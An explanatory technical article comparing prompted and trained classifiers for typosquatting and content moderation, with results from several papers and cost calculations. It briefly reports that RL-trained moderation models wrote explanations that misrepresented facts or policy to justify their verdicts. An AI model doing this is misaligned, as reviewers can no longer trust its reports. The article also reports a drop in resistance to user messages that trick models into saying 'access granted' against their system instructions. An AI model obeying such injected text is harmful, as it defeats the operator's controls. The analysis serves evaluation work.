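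- The paper includes no rule-based baseline, such as a limit on edit distance. Because the genuine domains belong to popular brands and everything else is fake, a program that merely looked up each name in a list of popular domains could score close to 100%. In live traffic, where most names are neither famous nor fake, the same program would be useless.

#### The error on duke-energy.com

An accuracy of 98% implies about eight errors, but Welch names only one, the trained Phi-4's false alarm on `duke-energy.com`. Welch attributes it to the name's resemblance to typosquats, but the model may also have learned a wrong label from its training data. Duke Energy is in the S&P 500, so o3-mini may have had to invent look-alikes of its address, and `duke-energy.com` is an obvious choice. Searching the training set for the name would show whether it was mislabeled.

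The paper also doesn't report how many of the other errors were false alarms. If all eight errors were false alarms, the model flagged 5% of the genuine domains. At that rate, it would raise more than 100,000 false alarms on 2.1 million legitimate names, which is roughly how many new names DomainLynx processed in a month. If `duke-energy.com` was the only false alarm, the model would raise about 14,000.

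### How training differs from a prompt

A prompt changes the numbers that pass through the model during one request. The weights, which determine how the model processes those numbers, stay the same, so the model returns to its earlier behaviour as soon as the developer deletes the prompt. Fine-tuning on labels changes the weights as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and a training domain, and computes the probability of the correct label.
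2. Software computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 90% gives 0.11.
3. The software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. The process repeats with other examples.

Training changes the model's weights, and the new weights apply to every input. It rewards any change that makes the right label more likely, even if the model doesn't use the rules in the prompt. For example, the model could learn to answer in one word or memorize particular brands.

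### The theoretical limits of prompting

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prompt can do inside an attention layer, the part of a transformer where each token gathers information from earlier ones. Let aⱼ be the share of attention that goes to input token j without a prompt, and let t be the layer's output. A prompt that attracts a share α of the attention changes both:

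a′ⱼ = (1 − α) aⱼ

t′ = (1 − α) t + α p

Suppose the model receives `gogle` as two tokens, "go" and "gle", which get 60% and 40% of its attention. If adding a prompt takes up half the attention, the shares fall to 30% and 20%, but their ratio is still 3 to 2. Fine-tuning can change this ratio because it changes the weights that determine how much attention each token gets.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills from the original training, but can't teach a completely new task that needs new attention patterns. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit for a one-layer transformer. It constructs examples that the model can't learn through a trainable prompt, however long the prompt is.

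The formula holds only if the layer's other inputs stay fixed. In a model with many layers, the prompt changes the inputs to later layers, so it can indirectly change their attention patterns. Theorists later proved that prompts can make some transformers approximate any function in a broad class. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) examines whether this is possible even with random, untrained weights.

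These proofs mostly concern soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that software optimises directly and that need not match any text. Soft prompts can produce a much wider range of outputs than text prompts. Petrov and colleagues tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. With a single soft token, they found at least 46,812 different ten-token outputs. Results about soft prompts therefore may not apply to instructions written in English.

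#### Text prompts

A counting argument sets a limit for text. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ prompts of n tokens. There are 2ᴺ ways to label N domains True or False. A prompt can produce every possible labelling only if Vⁿ ≥ 2ᴺ, which means:

n ≥ N / log₂V

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a prompt needs at least 154 tokens to be able to specify any possible two-class labelling of 2,300 domains. This limit seldom matters, because most real prompts are longer and almost all of those labellings are random patterns that nobody would want.

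*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves stricter limits for text prompts. Finding the best prompt for a given model and task is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Automatic prompt search can therefore find a good prompt but can't guarantee that it is the best. The paper also proves that no transformer with fixed weights can solve every task through prompts of reasonable length, and that a prompt much longer than the task tends to produce the same answer for every input of the same length.

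They advise keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. Taken literally, this would rule out long policies for one-word verdicts, yet a 3,000-word policy improved moderation of Bluesky posts. This may be because the theorems cover arbitrary tasks, while a real policy describes concepts already covered in the model's training.

Another of their results, more useful to a developer, is that a prompt's performance on a set of examples carries over to new ones only if the number of examples grows roughly in line with the prompt's length. A long prompt tuned on 100 domains may therefore fit those domains by luck.

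Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. In simplified form, with τ standing for a possible task:

P(y | s, x) = Σ_τ P(τ | s, x) · P(y | τ, x)

The prompt changes the probability the model assigns to each task, but not what the model does on that task. If the original training gave a task zero probability, no prompt can raise it. Genewein and colleagues conclude that only changing the model's weights can overcome some of these limits.

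Detecting typosquatting probably doesn't run into those obstacles. The models' training text discusses typosquatting at length, and Phi-4 reached 91% from a prompt alone. The main obstacles there are reliability and information that the name doesn't contain, such as who owns the domain.

### Training on labels and training on policies

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that traditional safety classifiers are not given the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. Changing the policy therefore means retraining the classifier. The tests with swapped codebooks showed that fine-tuning can strengthen the old mapping from texts to labels even when the training prompt includes the definitions.

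The alternative is to train a model to apply whatever policy it receives.

#### CoPE

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B on policies that contradict each other. The same post might violate one hate speech policy and be acceptable under another, so the model can't learn a single correct label for the post and has to use the policy text.

The method depends on clear policies, because a vague policy lets the model fall back on general ideas of what is offensive. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus reword each policy without changing its meaning. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same posts. People reviewed only the posts on which the two sets of labels differed, and then rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

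They then made stricter and more lenient versions of each policy. In some subject areas, they also made small variations, such as removing a group from the list of protected groups. This could turn one policy into 15 to 25. The tests used posts and policy variations that were not in the training data. The table gives F1 scores.

| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% |
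| Hate speech (public Ethos dataset) | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, in every row. CoPE returns a single token in under 200 milliseconds. Part of CoPE's lead may come from a better threshold for flagging. On harassment, for example, GPT-4o was right every time it flagged a post but caught only 17% of the violations.

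The results don't isolate the effect of the training, because the researchers didn't report scores for Gemma 2 9B without it. Most of the test labels also came from the same kind of process as the training labels, and the test policies were variations on the same original policies. Ethos, an outside dataset, is a harder test, and CoPE only tied with GPT-4o on it.

Chakrabarti and colleagues left out policies that require a judgment about the author's intentions, because readers can't apply them consistently. Welch's prompt requires that judgment because it tells the model to look for names "designed to mislead". A developer would have to replace that phrase with a feature visible in the name before using Chakrabarti and colleagues' method.

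#### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that read a developer's policy and reason about it before giving a verdict. They follow an approach OpenAI first developed for an internal tool, in which reinforcement learning rewarded the model for matching human experts' judgments.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models with the versions they were trained from, a comparison that CoPE's evaluation lacks. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them.

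| Model | All policies right | 2022 moderation test (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The gain looks much larger on the internal test, partly because the model has to be right on every policy at once. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. With five policies and independent errors, accuracy on each policy would only have to rise from about 80% to 86% to produce the increase from 32.5% to 46.3%.

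The training also made it easier for a user's message to trick the models into saying "access granted" against the system message's instructions. In OpenAI's tests, the larger model's success rate at resisting fell from 78.0% to 72.8%, and the smaller one's from 63.9% to 51.2%. These were chat tests, and the models aren't intended for chat, but a post to be labelled could contain a similar trick.

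A developer can change the policy of a prompted classifier by supplying new text. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which developers can use as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). But OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

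#### Reinforcement learning at Meta

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, looked for a way to train with fewer labels. They worked on three moderation tasks from Meta's products, mostly with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each training example, the model writes a group of answers and each one receives a reward R. The training then favours answers that did better than the group's average:

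Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose three of four answers are right and score 1, while the fourth scores 0. The right answers each get an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. In practice, a tiny number added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.

With a few hundred examples, this method often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning with tens of thousands. On one task, Liu and colleagues trained on only the 61 of 677 examples where the model's repeated answers disagreed. The F1 score was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 examples and 0.79 for the 566 easy ones. This may be because, when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, a reward based only on correctness gives each an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the example.

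Much of the gain seems to be in consistency. When Liu and colleagues added reinforcement learning to a model that had already had ordinary fine-tuning, the chance that a single answer was right rose from 72% to 82%. Before the reinforcement learning, the majority of 32 answers was right in 77% of cases, so the model could already reach some correct verdicts that it often missed on a single try. The researchers describe the training as improving the selection of answers more than the underlying ability. This is similar to Petrov and colleagues' view that prompting draws on skills the model already has.

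When training rewarded only the final label, the written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and became an empty preamble to the verdict. When the model had ordinary fine-tuning first, its explanations kept their structure but often misrepresented the facts or the policy to support the expected label. Liu and colleagues therefore added rewards for format, length and the quality of the reasoning, which a second model judged against a rubric. On one task, all four rewards together raised Qwen3 8B's F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. Even so, an accurate verdict from such a model doesn't guarantee that its explanation is sound.

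### Changing the policy by editing stored cases

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, put the policy in neither the prompt nor the weights. Their system, CaseLaw, classifies posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu by comparing them with earlier cases:

1. A trained model summarises the post in a fixed format and keeps the phrases that might break a rule.
2. An embedding model, like the one in DomainLynx, turns the summary into a list of numbers.
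3. Software finds the 16 most similar cases in a library.
4. Each case votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the post, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

Moderators change the policy by relabeling the affected cases. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, each labeled with one of four levels of risk. New exemptions, such as for legal information, changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

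| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |
| Prompt with unchanged examples | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

The fine-tuned model scored far higher than the prompted one at first, but its score fell by about 12 points when the policy changed, while the prompted model's fell by about 4. All the methods except CaseLaw used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, so stronger models might do much better when prompted.

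Lu and colleagues don't say that they retrained the fine-tuned model after the change, and its scores suggest that they didn't. A model that was right 77% of the time and kept applying the old policy would still be right on about 62% of the posts, plus a few that it had got wrong under the old policy. Its actual scores of 65% to 66% are close to that. The comparison therefore covers only a classifier that nobody updated, so it doesn't show that relabelling cases works better than retraining on the same new labels.

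Relabelling also takes work. If the affected posts were evenly spread, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in the library needed new labels. A smaller library would be easier to maintain but less accurate, since the average F1 fell from 83.8% with 40,000 cases to 64.0% with 1,000. CaseLaw also needed 100,000 annotated posts to train the model that writes the summaries.

For typosquatting, an operator could use a similar library to reclassify all deceptive additions at once, but it would be less suited to single exceptions. A stored case for `duke-energy.com` counts as only one vote, and stored cases of similar fakes could outvote it, so a list of genuine domains is safer.

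### A trained classifier against prompted models in 2026

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained classifier with other models. The classifier flags harmful requests and responses in conversations with AI assistants. It learned one fixed policy with 14 categories, needs no prompt, and returns a score for each category without writing any text. The other models received the same policy in a prompt, apart from one with its own built-in policy. The comparison included newer general-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but none of the strongest commercial models.

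The prompted DeepSeek model classified requests almost as well as the trained classifier, with an F1 of 88.5% compared with 88.8%. The gap was wider on responses, where the best prompted model scored 81.3% and the trained classifier scored 89.0%.

The difference on requests was much larger when Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe items. The trained classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. With a limit of 10%, the classifier caught 88.6% and DeepSeek caught 87.3%. Reasoning models usually reach a verdict before they write the label, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1 and a stricter threshold discards many correct detections.

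Better prompting can help a model catch more violations. When Liu and colleagues asked a model to give a first verdict, review the evidence and then give a final one, the share of violations it caught at 90% precision rose from 5% to 59% on one task. Less reasoning can also help. Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% of harmful requests at a low reasoning setting and 66.1% at its highest.

#### A worked comparison of cost and errors

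Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and each classifier flags 5% of the safe ones, or 4,950 false alarms. The table applies the published detection rates and amounts of computation to this example, using the reasoning setting that caught the most harmful requests in testing. A TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | False alarms per catch | Compute per catch (TFLOP) |
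|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 786 | 6.3 | 1,250 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 706 | 7.0 | 18,060 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 661 | 7.5 | 4,520 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 551 | 9.0 | 7,680 |

The trained classifier caught 11% more harmful requests than Qwen while using about one fourteenth of the compute per request caught. The compute figures are averages over requests and responses, based on the assumption that the software processes the policy once and reuses the result. A prompted classifier of domain names would use less compute because its inputs are short.

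The test favours the trained classifier in some ways. The same company built the classifier and the test, and wrote the policy. The panel of language models that supplied the training labels agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. After Ovalle and colleagues removed public benchmark items whose labels clearly conflicted with the policy, the trained classifier's average F1 on requests was 94.1% and the best prompted model's was 94.2%. The trained classifier's advantage in accuracy is therefore uncertain outside the company's own test, but its advantage in cost remains.

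### What each approach needs

Writing a prompt is a faster way to start than training a model. Liu and colleagues report that at Meta, policy makers first label a few hundred examples, and training expert reviewers then takes about two months. Expanding this set to a few thousand labels usually takes several more months and costs at least ten times as much. A developer can write a prompt and try it on the first few hundred examples in an afternoon. When the policy changes, the developer edits the prompt and tests it again, although the model may not follow every edit.

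Training makes more sense when the policy is stable and the volume is high. A small classifier that returns a score is fast, and gives the same input the same score much more reliably than a model that writes out its reasoning. However, retraining the classifier can change its scores. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuned moderation models with similar accuracy labelled the same posts differently because of choices as minor as the random seed.

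Training often starts with a prompt. Prompted language models supplied many of the labels for CoPE and Iris Content Guard, and o3-mini generated many of Welch's training domains. A developer can use an expensive prompted model to label a sample, have people check the doubtful cases, and train a cheap classifier on the result. The classifier will also learn any labeling mistakes that nobody catches, as may have happened with `duke-energy.com`.

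A trained classifier and a prompted model can also work in sequence. OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to find content in sensitive areas, then has a reasoning model apply the detailed policy to it. Even so, this reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Based on published figures, running Iris Content Guard on everything takes 9.8 TFLOP per item. Sending the roughly 10% of items it flags to DeepSeek adds an average of about 5 TFLOP per item, for a total of about 15, compared with 52.5 for running DeepSeek on everything. But DeepSeek never receives what Iris misses, which at that threshold is about 11% of harmful requests.
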